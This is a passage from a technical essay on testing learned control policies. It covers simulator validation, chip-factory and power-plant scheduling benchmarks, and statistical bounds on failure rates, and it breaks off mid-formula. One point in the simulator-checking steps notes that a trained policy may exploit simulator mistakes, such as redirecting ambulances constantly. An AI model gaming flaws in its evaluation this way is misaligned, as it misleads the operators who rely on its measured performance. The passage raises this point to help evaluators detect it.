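Simulators often treat parts of a system as independent when they share a cause of failure. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents buy computing services that run across local devices, nearby "edge" computers and the cloud. They then replayed, on three containers (isolated software environments), one for each of these levels, the tasks that the simulated market had accepted. The replay is a useful test of the simulator, although the market was not a learned policy.

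In one replay of 50 rounds, Lovén and colleagues shut down the cloud container before round 25 and left it off. All 72 tasks in the earlier rounds finished. None of the 78 later tasks did, because each needed the cloud container for its last step, which combined the results of its earlier steps. The simulator still gave a success rate of 98.7% for these later tasks. The other two containers completed all 234 of their calls after the shutdown, so a monitor that counted successful calls would have shown three-quarters of calls succeeding.

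The simulator had no way to represent a shutdown and went on as if the cloud were still there, so the 98.7% was not a forecast of what would happen after a shutdown. The replay's result of zero shouldn't be taken as typical, because a real service would probably have a spare container and the replay had none.

The comparison also makes the simulator seem to match the containers better than it did, because success meant meeting a deadline in the simulator but only finishing in the containers. On that basis, both scored 100% before the shutdown. In a separate replay at the same load without a shutdown, the simulator missed one deadline in 150, while the containers met only one in 150.

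That separate replay exposed a second shared cause. The simulator placed a queue at each of the three levels, with a separate limit on simultaneous tasks. In the containers, the typical wait at each level was zero, and the delay arose in the single language model that all three used. The simulator therefore understated the effect of load on response times by a factor of about five. Lovén and colleagues used one set of tasks on one machine and assumed the network delays, so the factor itself may not carry over to other systems.

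### Behaviour in the tails

The containers also had more very slow responses than the simulator. At high load, Lovén and colleagues' ratio of slow to typical response times was 1.40 on the containers and 1.18 in the simulator. At low load, it was 1.67 and 1.13. Correcting the simulator's average would still have left it with too few very slow responses.

Suppose that nine out of ten of the ambulance service's hospital handovers take 20 minutes and the tenth takes two hours, for an average of 30 minutes. A simulator in which every handover takes 30 minutes has the right average, but it leaves out the two-hour delays.

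The team could fix this by drawing each handover time independently at random from the records. If one in ten handovers takes two hours and four ambulances are at the hospital, the chance that all four face a two-hour wait is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But long handovers usually have a common cause, such as a full emergency department. If all four waits are long or short together, the chance is one in ten. Both versions match the full distribution of recorded handover times exactly, but the second makes four two-hour waits at once 1,000 times as likely.

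Human dispatchers would take back control once handover times exceeded the service's declared limit, but by then the policy would already have sent 40% of the fleet into the queue.

### Open factory models and real factory data

Adding detail to a testbed can change both how well a method performs and which method looks best. Stöckermann and colleagues compared two open models of chip factories, Minifab and SMT2020, with data from a real factory. Minifab has five machines, while SMT2020 has over 1,000 machines and ten products. The real factory is about the same size as SMT2020 but makes more than ten times as many products. SMT2020 also treats the machines in a group as interchangeable. In the real factory, some machines can't perform every operation of their group, and the same operation can take longer on one machine than on another.

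The researchers ran all three in the same commercial simulator, so that differences in software could not explain the results. The "real" results are therefore also simulated, and the learned policies never controlled a working factory.

Even simple rules performed very differently in the two open models. The figures below are total tardiness, scaled so that the worst rule in each model scores 100.

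| Rule | Minifab | SMT2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| Critical ratio (time left divided by work left) | 68.2 | 2.4 |
| Shortest remaining work first | 61.5 | 87.8 |
| Shortest next step first | 87.1 | 100.0 |
| Earliest due date first | 73.5 | 25.3 |

The best rule in Minifab was almost the worst in SMT2020, and the worst rule in Minifab came second in SMT2020. This may be partly because SMT2020 applies these rules only after several others, such as giving priority to urgent batches.

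Stöckermann and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and with evolution strategies. PPO adjusts a policy from frequent feedback during an episode. Evolution strategies generate many random variations of a policy, score each on a complete episode, and move towards the best ones. PPO achieved significant improvements only in Minifab. Evolution strategies reduced tardiness by more than 10% in both open models, but by at most 4% with the real factory's data. They increased throughput by several percent in the open models and by at most 1% with the factory's data.

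The smaller gain has at least two possible causes. The real factory is more complicated, and its engineers had already tuned its dispatching rules by hand, so the learned policy had a stronger baseline to beat. The policy also controlled only some groups of machines there, and in all three models the gains grew as it controlled more of them. The experiment can't separate these effects. Gains of a few percent would still be worth a lot of money to a chip factory, but the percentages from the open models aren't a reliable guide to the gains in a real one.

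The best figures also leave out some losses. When the researchers tested policies for the real factory on several product mixes, the policies did slightly worse than the existing rules on at least one mix for each measure. For a safety-critical service, those losses may matter more than the largest gain.

### Checking a simulator

A team can check where a simulator agrees with records and note where there are no records to compare it with, but no check can show that the simulator is right in general. For the invented ambulance service, the team could do this as follows.

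1. Reproduce current practice. The team sets up the simulator with one year's records, then runs the nearest-ambulance rule on the next year's calls and compares the result with what happened. If the simulator can't reproduce the dispatchers the service already has, its results for a new policy are worth little.
2. Compare whole distributions. The team checks the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th percentile of journey, handover and response times, for each district and time of day. It also checks how often several ambulances are unavailable together, and how quickly waits grow as calls increase. Each comparison must use the same definition on both sides. A year has about 730 shifts, so the worst 1% contains only seven, and the records can say little about anything rarer.
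3. Replay known incidents. The team picks events that it did not use to build the simulator, such as a bridge closure or a radio failure, and starts the simulation from the recorded state just before. The simulated service should get into similar trouble. If the simulator has no radio network to switch off, that is an omission, and a drill on a test system may be the only way to study it.
4. Vary the uncertain settings. Nobody may know the exact information delay or override rate, so the team runs the tests across a plausible range. If the policy passes with a 10-second delay and fails with 40 seconds, the team has to measure the delay before it can use either result.
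5. Look at where the learned policy goes. Agreement with the records covers only situations that the current dispatchers create. A policy that trains in the simulator may find others and profit from mistakes in them. If simulated ambulances can turn round instantly, for instance, the policy may learn to redirect them constantly. A surprisingly large gain is a reason to watch some complete shifts and look for this kind of trick.
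6. List every known omission next to the claim it weakens.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, give a rule for using such a list: a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs, so strong evidence on one point does not make up for missing evidence on another. Part of the ambulance service's list might look like this:

| Omission in the simulator | Claim it weakens | Evidence that would help |
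|---|---|---|
| Position reports arrive instantly | For a life-threatening call, the policy never sends an ambulance more than 15 minutes away when a closer one is suitable | Simulated shifts with measured delays |
| Crews accept every assignment | No call waits more than two minutes while a suitable ambulance is free | Refusals at the rate in the dispatch log |
| The policy answers immediately | The same two-minute limit | Timings on the control room's computers at peak demand |
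| Dispatchers never override the policy | The measured failure rate applies to the service as it will run | Trials with dispatchers at the controls |
| Handover times are independent | No district goes without cover for more than 30 minutes in a shift | Handover times taken from whole recorded days |

Running a million more shifts in the same simulator would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but every omission listed in this table would remain.

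## Comparing the policy with simple rules and exact solvers

If a learned dispatcher averages 7.6 minutes per call in a simulator, the ambulance team can't tell whether that is good until it compares that average with what other methods, called baselines, achieve on the same calls.

### Which baselines a test needs

The comparison with current practice matters most to patients, because it shows whether adopting the policy would change anything for them. In the invented service, current practice is what the human dispatchers do, including the exceptions they make to their own rule. Comparing the policy with a simple rule, such as always sending the nearest free ambulance, shows whether the service needs a learned policy. The team should tune the rule as carefully as the policy, because an untuned rule is easy to beat.

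As in ICU-Sepsis, an optimum shows how much room for improvement is left. Suppose the simple rule averages 8.0 minutes, the policy 7.6 and the best possible dispatching 6.8. The policy has then closed a third of the gap between the rule and the optimum. But if the solver knew every call in advance, as Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's did, no real dispatcher could reach 6.8 minutes, and some of the remaining gap exists because the policy can't know future calls.

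The solver must also work on the same problem as the policy. If the solver can use ambulances from the next county and the policy can't, the gap between their results partly measures the value of the extra ambulances.

### Unit commitment and the optimality ratio

Unit commitment is the problem of deciding which generators, or units, to run in each hour to meet electricity demand at the lowest cost. A running unit has a minimum output and can change its output only at a limited rate. After being switched on or off, it must stay that way for a set time. Grid operators usually solve the problem with mixed-integer linear programming, which handles both on/off decisions and continuous quantities such as power output. During the search, the solver keeps track of the cheapest schedule it has found and a lower bound, which is a proven minimum on the cost of any schedule. The difference between that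 schedule's cost and the lower bound is the optimality gap.

Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained scheduling agents on data from a competition run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The data describe a simplified Irish power system with 51 fuel-burning units. Each instance covers 72 hours and so requires 3,672 on/off decisions. The test used 100 instances the agents had not seen. An agent chose which units to run, and a separate program, the dispatcher, then set each unit's output.

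The competition's measure is the optimality ratio:

optimality ratio = (fuel and start-up cost of the policy's schedule) / (the same cost in the benchmark's solution).

The agents couldn't reach a ratio of 1 because they had only the 51 units, while the benchmark's solution also used hydro plants and batteries, which supplied about 7% of the energy. Pramita and O'Sullivan therefore solved the problem again without hydro and batteries. That optimum had a median ratio of 1.090, so a policy with a ratio of 1.12 is about 3% above the lowest cost possible with those units. The solver proved optimality in 77 instances and came within 0.46% of its bound in the rest.

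The ratio also ignores unserved demand. When Pramita and O'Sullivan replayed the benchmark's on/off decisions without its hydro plants and batteries, the ratio was 1.020, lower than the optimum's only because the schedule left 6.6% of demand unserved. They therefore added a penalised cost, with a charge of $12,533 per megawatt-hour of unserved demand and $500 per megawatt-hour of surplus.

### A simple rule against the learned agents

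The study's simple rule, merit order, switches on the cheapest units first until their capacity covers demand plus a chosen margin. The table compares it with other methods. An instance counts as "demand met" if less than 1 megawatt-hour of demand goes unserved over the 72 hours.

| Method | Cost above optimum | Penalised cost above optimum | Demand met | Average units running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
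| Optimum without hydro and batteries | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12.9 |
| Merit order, no margin | 1.6% | 24.3% | 19% | 12.7 |
| Merit order, 20% margin | 7.1% | 10.1% | 66% | 15.1 |
| The same 26 units always on | 63.2% | 198% | 92% | 26.0 |
| Agent trained from scratch on the full cost | 43.5% | 48% | about 90% | 27.6 |
| Imitation of the optimum | −0.9% | 253% | 0% | 12.9 |
| Imitation, then cautious fine-tuning | 2.6% | 5.2% | 71% | 14.8 |

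No single column is enough to choose a method. Imitation appears to beat the optimum on fuel and start-up cost. Leaving 26 units on all the time meets more demand than any merit-order rule. Merit order with no margin has the lowest cost of the rules but the highest penalised cost.

Pramita and O'Sullivan trained agents from scratch with PPO and with a deep Q-network (DQN), a method that learns to predict the value of each action. In every set-up, the agents ran about twice the optimal number of units, at 39–64% higher cost. The number of units rose with demand, but it varied around a level that was far too high. The PPO agents' costs were between 6% lower and 14% higher than those of a fixed set of units that served the same share of demand. Without that baseline, a reader might give the PPO agents credit for following demand.

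### Why the agents ran spare units

During training, the agents explored by making some choices at random, separately for each unit, so they could by chance switch off a unit they needed. Losing a 200-megawatt unit for an hour could leave 200 megawatt-hours unserved, a penalty of about $2.5 million. Keeping a spare unit on typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour. Even at $3,000, the spare is worth its cost if the chance of such a loss is above about one in 800. Spare units therefore protected the agents from the effects of their own exploration, but in the tests, with exploration off, they mostly added cost.

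Pramita and O'Sullivan checked this explanation by randomly flipping the merit-order rule's decisions and finding the number of units that then gave the lowest training cost. That number rose from 14.7 with no flips to 22.4 when each decision had a 10% chance of being flipped, and to 27.8 at 20%.

They also scored both methods on the agents' own training reward. With exploration off, the rule did better than every agent, by a factor of about 1.6 to 5. With similar amounts of randomness in both, the agents' costs were 16–63% lower than the rule's. This suggests that the agents had learned a good solution to the training problem, which included their own random actions. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because their randomness mostly affected units for which their policies were uncertain, while the rule's affected all units evenly.

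The most direct experiment further trained a policy that ran few spare units, while flipping some of its decisions. Without flips, the policy ended with 15.0 units. With flip rates from 2% to 20%, it ended with 17.0 to 19.1 units, and its penalised cost rose from 4.5% above the optimum to between 13% and 62% above.

Insurance probably doesn't explain everything. At a flip rate of 20%, the calculation with the merit-order rule predicted 27.8 units rather than 19.1. A set-up that explored very little by the end of training still ran 26 or 27 units, although the prediction was 18 or 19. DQN agents that started with few units added more even when they almost never explored.

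Any team can easily score a learned policy and a simple rule on the reward used to train the policy. If the rule scores higher, something went wrong in training. If the policy scores higher but does worse on the outcomes that matter for the service, the problem is more likely to be the reward.

### Remedies and their worst cases

Training a policy to copy the optimal schedules removed the spare units, but the policy still failed to meet demand in every test instance. Although the study's imitation policies matched 98.9–99.6% of their teachers' decisions, this one failed because small errors led it into situations that its examples didn't cover.

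Pramita and O'Sullivan then fine-tuned this policy with reinforcement learning, using smaller training steps and no bonus for exploring. This brought its cost to 2.6% above the optimum and its penalised cost to 5.2% above, about half the figure for the best merit-order rule. But it still left demand unserved in 29% of instances, and a close variant did so in 22%. The optimal schedules met demand in every instance, so these failures were avoidable.

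The policy was more useful as a guide for the solver. Wherever the policy assigned a probability close to 1 that a unit should be off, Pramita and O'Sullivan fixed that decision and left the rest to the solver. They compared this with fixing the same number of decisions chosen by the imitation policy, and with a merit-order rule. The table shows extra cost relative to the best schedule found by any unrestricted run.

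| Source of the fixed decisions | Decisions fixed | Speed-up | Mean extra cost | Worst extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy, strict threshold | 59% | 3.8× | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Imitation policy, same number | 59% | 4.9× | 0.15% | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuned policy, looser threshold | 64% | 6.6× | 0.19% | 4.5% |
| Imitation policy, same number | 64% | 8.8× | 0.60% | 27.9% |
| Merit order, 50% margin | 62% | 8.1× | 3.46% | 30.3% |

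At the strict threshold, the fine-tuned and imitation policies have nearly the same average, but their worst cases are 1.1% and 8.9%, respectively. The 8.9% came from one of three imitation training runs, and the other two were indistinguishable from the fine-tuned policy. The evidence is firmer at the looser threshold, where the worst case was between 15.7% and 27.9% in every imitation run, compared with 0.9% to 4.5% for fine-tuning.

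### Counting all the computing and repair time

According to Liu and colleagues, a fair comparison of complete systems gives each one the same scheduling problem, information, computing environment and time budget, and holds the finished schedules to the same standard. The time budget has to cover any repair, search and checking that follow the model's answer.

*A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026), an entry in the EPRI competition, describes a neural network that took 0.03% of the solver's time, making it over 3,000 times faster. But only 31.6% of its schedules were feasible (obeyed all the constraints). A repair program made all of them feasible and raised the time to 0.16% of the solver's. Adding a solver run to lower the schedules' cost brought the total to 1.46%, or about 70 times faster than the solver alone.

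*Learning to Fix* (Fritz, Makrides and colleagues, 2026), which describes the winning entry, includes the solver's time in its results. When Fritz and colleagues accepted every prediction of a simple model, the system gave a feasible schedule in only 58 of 525 test instances, and was 421 times faster on average over those 58. When they left about a fifth of the decisions to the solver, 524 schedules were feasible and the average speed-up was 20.8 times. This average counts easy and hard instances equally. The mean running time fell from 60.35 seconds to 4.70, a factor of about 13, which is the speed-up for someone who has to solve all the instances.

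The software that runs after the policy also has to be the same for every method compared. In Pramita and O'Sullivan's test, the optimal on/off schedule had a ratio of 1.090 with a dispatcher that looked four hours ahead, but 1.130 with one that spread the load over all running units. With the second dispatcher, even the optimal schedule met demand in none of the instances. In *BOLT* (2026), a job-shop study, replacing the rule for moving vehicles with one from an earlier study shortened the schedules by 11% or more in some tests, with the same learned policy.

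### When a solver's result is not the optimum

Some comparisons use a solver's unfinished result as the reference. Liu and colleagues describe one in which Zhao and colleagues stopped the solver CPLEX after 1,800 seconds and used its best schedule as the reference, even when CPLEX hadn't proved it optimal. If a solver stops with a schedule that costs 104 and a lower bound of 100, a learned schedule that costs 105 is about 1% worse than the solver's but could be as much as 5% worse than the optimum. Fritz and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring every method against the solver's lower bound. *BOLT* states that its distance from the solver's best schedule is not an optimality gap.

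A policy can also seem better than optimal if the solver it is compared with stops early. Za'ter and colleagues' full system found a cheaper schedule than the solver in about 20% of test instances, which was possible because they let the solver stop once its solution was within 0.25% of its bound on the optimal cost.

Comparison with a badly configured solver can make a policy look better than it is. On one processor thread with a 100-second limit, Pramita and O'Sullivan's solver ran out of time in 42% of instances, and its schedules cost 2.4% more than the best ones found. When they gave it the merit-order schedule as a starting point, the average excess cost fell to 0.10%. A team that skipped this step would credit its policy with an advantage that the solver could have gained from a one-line rule.

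The time limit can determine which method performs better. *BOLT* compares its learned policy with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good schedules. The policy found better schedules within its short time budget, but the genetic algorithm did better on the instances with 50 modules when it had ten minutes. The team should therefore base the time limit on the real deadline, which is seconds for dispatching an ambulance and may be many minutes for scheduling the next day's power stations.

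Liu and colleagues conclude that the studies they audited don't support any general ranking of learning and optimisation. They chose the studies to illustrate different designs, so the audit can't show how common unfinished references are.

### The effect of perfect foresight

The agents and the solver in Pramita and O'Sullivan's study knew demand, wind and sunshine for all 72 hours. This favours the solver, which can optimise the exact problem being scored, and gives the agents no credit for reacting to surprises. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of safe-learning benchmarks, points out that real operators have to solve the problem again as forecasts change. With uncertain forecasts, some of the agents' spare units would be useful as reserve, so running them might be less wasteful than it looks. Pramita and O'Sullivan raise this possibility but did not test it.

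An older study suggests that solvers can outperform learned agents without perfect foresight. In *Reinforcement Learning and Mixed-Integer Programming for Power Plant Scheduling*, O'Malley, de Mars and colleagues (2022) gave solvers and learned agents ten minutes to plan the next day, then calculated each plan's cost under 5,000 possible outcomes for demand and wind. Over 40 test days, the agents' average costs were higher than the solvers' for every system size from 10 to 50 units. With 50 units, the two agents' plans cost 28% and 106% more than the best solver's.

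On the median day, however, the better agent roughly matched a solver that keeps a fixed reserve, as grid operators' solvers do, for systems of up to 30 units. The agents' averages were higher because they left large amounts of demand unserved on a few days. They sometimes ran too few units, the opposite of the fault in the EPRI study. O'Malley and colleagues had softened the penalty for unserved demand during training, and their agents chose units one at a time, taking earlier choices into account. Either difference might explain the contrast.

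A policy that matched current practice could still have been cheaper. Plans from a solver that minimised average cost over 13 scenarios cost 4.1–4.4% less than plans from the solver with a fixed reserve. Every method had to commit to its on/off plan the day before, so this study didn't test whether a learned policy gains by reacting during the day.

### Why a method needs several training runs

Policies trained the same way but with different seeds can behave very differently, as the four robot-arm policies did. A team judging a training method, rather than one finished policy, therefore needs to train with several seeds.

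Pramita and O'Sullivan trained most of their set-ups three times. For one PPO set-up, penalised cost averaged 112% above the optimum, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across runs. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the method's true average is about −5% to 229%. Five runs with the same average and spread would narrow it to 54% to 170%. For the final fine-tuned set-up, the cost gap before penalties was 2.6% with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, so three runs were enough to estimate that average closely.

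A team that trains only one policy can miss a result like the 8.9% worst case. With either of the other two imitation policies alone, it would have found no difference in quality from fine-tuning at the strict threshold.

### What to report

Pramita and O'Sullivan recommend that studies of learned unit-commitment schedulers report:

- the optimality ratio and its spread across instances, with a second version that prices unserved demand and surplus
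- the share of demand served and the share of feasible instances, with the dispatch method
- the gap to an optimum for exactly the same problem
- the result of a simple rule under the same dispatch and costing
- the number of units running, the unserved demand and surplus, and the amount of exploration
- the policy's score on its own training reward, compared with the rule's
- all results over at least three training runs, and preferably five or more, with separate validation instances for choosing which version of each policy to test

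A team should add computing time to this list, measured over the whole release path and including the slowest case. Fritz and colleagues' system took 4.7 seconds on average but 96 seconds in its slowest instance.

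## Estimating the failure rate from simulated runs

Suppose the ambulance team has written its failure rules, checked its simulator and run the policy for 1,000 simulated shifts without a failure. The team's limit is one failure in 10,000 shifts, but a policy that fails once every 500 shifts on average would still complete 1,000 shifts without a failure about 14% of the time. The team needs to work out which failure rates its results rule out.

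### When no episode fails

If each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n episodes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team chooses a small probability δ of passing a bad policy, say 5%, and finds the value of p at which a clean run has exactly that chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If n simulated shifts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate per shift at which this result would occur 5% of the time. Any policy with a higher failure rate would produce it less often. When the bound is small, it is close to 3/n, so 1,000 shifts without a failure rule out only rates above about one in 330 at 95% confidence.

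Solving for n instead gives the length of the test:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05 and p = 1/10,000, the team needs 29,956 shifts without a failure. One live dispatcher working two shifts a day would take 41 years. If a simulated shift takes ten seconds, 100 processors can finish in 50 minutes.

The 95% is the minimum chance that the test rejects a policy whose failure rate exceeds the limit, not the chance that a policy that passes is safe. If a vendor submits 1,000 policies that all exceed the limit, up to 50 may pass, and all of those would be unsafe.

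### When some episodes fail

A method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 extends this to k failures in n episodes. The upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i episodes fail. With k = 0 this reduces to the formula above. The more familiar "plus or minus two standard errors" breaks down here, because with no failures the estimated standard error is zero and so is the bound.

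Allowing a failure makes the test longer but makes a good policy more likely to pass. The table shows this for the ambulance limit at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Shifts needed | Years of live running | Pass rate if the policy fails 1 in 20,000 | Pass rate if it fails 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 41 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 65 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 86 | 39% | 97% |
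| 5 | about 105,100 | 144 | 57% | over 99% |

A policy with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit still fails the zero-failure test about a quarter of the time. There is little reason to choose the shortest test when simulated shifts take little compute.

The team has to choose the row before it starts. Suppose it runs 29,956 shifts, sees one failure and continues to 47,400, hoping for no more. A policy exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *CORE-RL* recommends a similar approach, adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves computing time, but it keeps the stated confidence only if the team plans the extra checks in advance and makes each one stricter.

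The formulas also assume independent episodes. GS and colleagues reset their simulator and draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode. An ambulance team that replays one year's records can't fully do this, because the year has only about 730 shifts. Replaying each shift 41 times gives nearly 30,000 runs but at most 730 patterns of demand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers the case where one failure changes the chance that the next run also fails.

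### Testing several conditions

If a team computes a 95% bound in each of nine conditions, the probability that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 45%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of conditions. To keep 95% confidence across all nine conditions, the team needs about 51,900 clean ambulance shifts per condition instead of 29,956, which brings the total to about 467,000.

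Whether a team needs the correction depends on how it will use the results. If it will release the policy only when all nine conditions pass, it doesn't need to adjust δ. A policy that is over the limit in even one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all nine. The team does need the correction if it plans to declare whichever conditions pass as the operating conditions, since some may have passed by luck. GS and colleagues use their results this way. They correct for the 9 to 15 settings within each group of tests on one policy, but not for the number of policies, so a buyer who tries four vendors' policies and takes the one that passes needs a further correction.

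Pooling the conditions takes fewer runs, but it can hide a high failure rate in one of them. In the earlier example, 2% of shifts were stretched, with few ambulances and many calls. If the team simulated 29,956 shifts without a failure, about 600 of them would be stretched, enough to show only that the failure rate on stretched shifts is below 0.5%. The team would do better to simulate stretched shifts separately and in larger numbers.

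### Bounds on averages

Clopper and Pearson's method works for yes-or-no outcomes. For an average, such as the mean response time or the mean return, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. If every episode's value lies between a and b, the chance that the average of n episodes exceeds the true mean μ by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a lower bound on the true mean:

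μ ≥ observed average − (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

An upper bound adds the same margin. The inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the margin is proportional to the range b − a, which must cover every value an episode could produce, not only those seen in the test.

Suppose no simulated shift can average more than 60 minutes per call. After 10,000 shifts, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.73 minutes. If the policy averaged 7.6 minutes over those shifts, the team could conclude only that its true mean is below about 8.3 minutes. That doesn't show that the policy beats a simple rule with a mean of 8.0 minutes. Showing that it does would take about 33,700 shifts.

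In *CORE-RL*, the assumed reward range is so wide that some of the bounds are useless. TRPO-Lagrangian earned an average reward of 21.7 on SafetyPointGoal, with a lower bound of −278. The margin of 300 implies an assumed range of 20,000. With heavy noise, the average reward fell to 0.95 and the bound to −299, so a buyer who looked only at the bounds could hardly tell a working policy from a broken one. Reducing the margin to 1 with that range would take about 900 million episodes. The same margin of 300 is tolerable on SafetyAnt, where the average reward was 2,863 and the bound was 2,563.

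One remedy is to estimate how often the reward falls below a threshold, such as 15, instead of estimating the average reward. A buyer could count the episodes below the threshold and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to that count. The bound doesn't depend on the range of possible rewards.

### CORE-RL's tests under noise

GS and colleagues repeated their 10,000-episode test of combined failures (missed goals or excess safety cost) under changed conditions, with 90% confidence overall. In one group of tests, they added Gaussian noise to the policy's observations, actions, or both, scaling it to the range of each quantity. The table gives TRPO-Lagrangian's observed failure rates on SafetyPointGoal.

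| Noise on actions | No observation noise | 5% observation noise | 10% observation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 38.9% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 39.7% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 39.6% | 68.2% |

Failures rose from 2.9% to 68% when 10% noise was added to both observations and actions, and the observation noise caused nearly all of the increase. A buyer who tested only with no noise and with noise on both would know that noise is a problem, but not that better sensors would help far more than better motors.

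The pattern doesn't hold for every robot. On SafetyAnt, 10% noise on the actions alone raised the same algorithm's failure rate from 0.8% to 36%. Noise can also make a policy look safer. The PPO ant exceeded its speed budget in 97.5% of episodes without noise and in none with 5% observation noise. However, it failed its task in 86% of the noisy episodes.

GS and colleagues also tested small worst-case disturbances, which had almost no effect on SafetyPointGoal. TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 2.9% of episodes with observation disturbances of up to 6%, but in 25% with uniform random noise at 5%. A true worst case shouldn't be milder than random noise of a similar size, so either the attack was weak or the 6% and 5% are measured on different scales. Either way, passing this test is poor evidence that a policy can withstand sensor errors.

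### Delay and changed dynamics

For SafetyCar, GS and colleagues also changed the simulated world. These are the results for TRPO-Lagrangian without observation noise.

| Change | Observed failure rate | Settings that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions delayed by 1 step | 4.1–4.6% | 1 of 3 |
| Actions delayed by 2 or 5 steps | 4.0–4.2% | 6 of 6 |
| Mass and friction scaled by 0.75, 1 or 1.25 | 4.6–5.3% | 0 of 9 |
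| Dynamics redrawn at random for each episode | 4.3–5.3% | 1 of 4 |
| New layouts of the course | 14.6–18.9% | 0 of 6 |

GS and colleagues write that the policy is not reliable under delay but has some tolerance for randomised dynamics, which appears to be the reverse of what their tables show. The policy passed in 7 of 12 delay settings, counting three with no delay, but in only 1 of 12 settings with randomised dynamics, counting eight with observation noise. The mismatch may arise because the accompanying figure plots reward, and the average reward fell from 23.4 to 18.6 with a five-step delay. The tables are the better guide for a decision based on the failure rate.

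In the tables, the failure rate was unexpectedly lower when the robot's commands were delayed. Averaged over the three levels of action noise, it was 4.7% with no delay and 4.1% with a five-step delay, a difference too large to attribute to chance. PPO's safety failures also fell, from 19.5% to 12.4%. The delay may make the robot move less effectively, or the simulator may be handling it wrongly. Someone should watch a few episodes before relying on the result.

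All four policies failed more often on the "mild" layouts than on the "hard" ones. TRPO failed in 20% of episodes on the original layouts, 95% on the mild ones and 67% on the hard ones. These labels are guesses about difficulty, so a team shouldn't assume that a policy that passes the setting labeled hardest will pass the rest.

### Verdicts near the limit

TRPO-Lagrangian narrowly failed the test on SafetyCar without noise. Its observed failure rate was 4.6%, but the upper bound was 5.1%, above the 5% limit. Without the Bonferroni correction for the other eight settings, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

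The policy passed when GS and colleagues added 5% Gaussian noise to its actions, and again at 10%. The noise probably didn't improve the driving. To pass, a policy had to fail in no more than about 450 episodes, and one with a true failure rate of 4.6% would do so by chance in roughly one test out of three. A buyer who assumed that the passing settings were the safe ones would be mistaking random variation for a real difference. Running more episodes would reduce this problem. If the rate stayed at 4.6% over 40,000 episodes, the bound would be about 4.8%. But more episodes wouldn't help a buyer choose between training methods, because the study has only one trained policy per algorithm.

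### Why more runs do not reduce simulator error

The difference between a test result and the real failure rate has two parts:

real rate − observed rate = (real rate − simulator's true rate) + (simulator's true rate − observed rate).

Extra runs shrink only the second part. Suppose a radio fault makes the ambulance policy fail in one real shift out of 2,000, and the simulator has no radio faults. A million simulated shifts without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about three in a million. The real rate would be at least 500 in a million, or at least five times the limit.

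In *CORE-RL*, the gap between the observed failure rate and its bound on SafetyPointGoal was 0.4 percentage points, but 5% observation noise moved the failure rate by 36 points. If the buyer doesn't know how noisy the real sensors are, it learns very little more about the real failure rate by running 100,000 episodes instead of 10,000. Once the statistical margin is much smaller than the plausible error in the simulator, the team's time is better spent measuring the real system.

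### Very low failure rates

Software that controls aircraft or reactors must usually meet a far stricter requirement than one failure in 10,000 shifts. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, which is over a million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

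Butler and Finelli also examined two proposed ways around this problem. The first was to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In the data they used, the later faults were so rare that finding the last one needed would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The second was to run several separately written programs and use the majority output. If three programs fail independently, each once in a million inputs, the combined system fails about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would. Showing that joint failures are rare enough requires as much testing as the original problem.

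In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of success if they really are, would take 11 billion miles. For crashes of any severity, which are much more common, the zero-failure test needs only 1.6 million miles without a crash. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the fatality rate before the cars went on sale.

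Schedulers are partly an exception, and Butler and Finelli described the reason. The expected time to the first failure in testing is

D = R × K × t / P,

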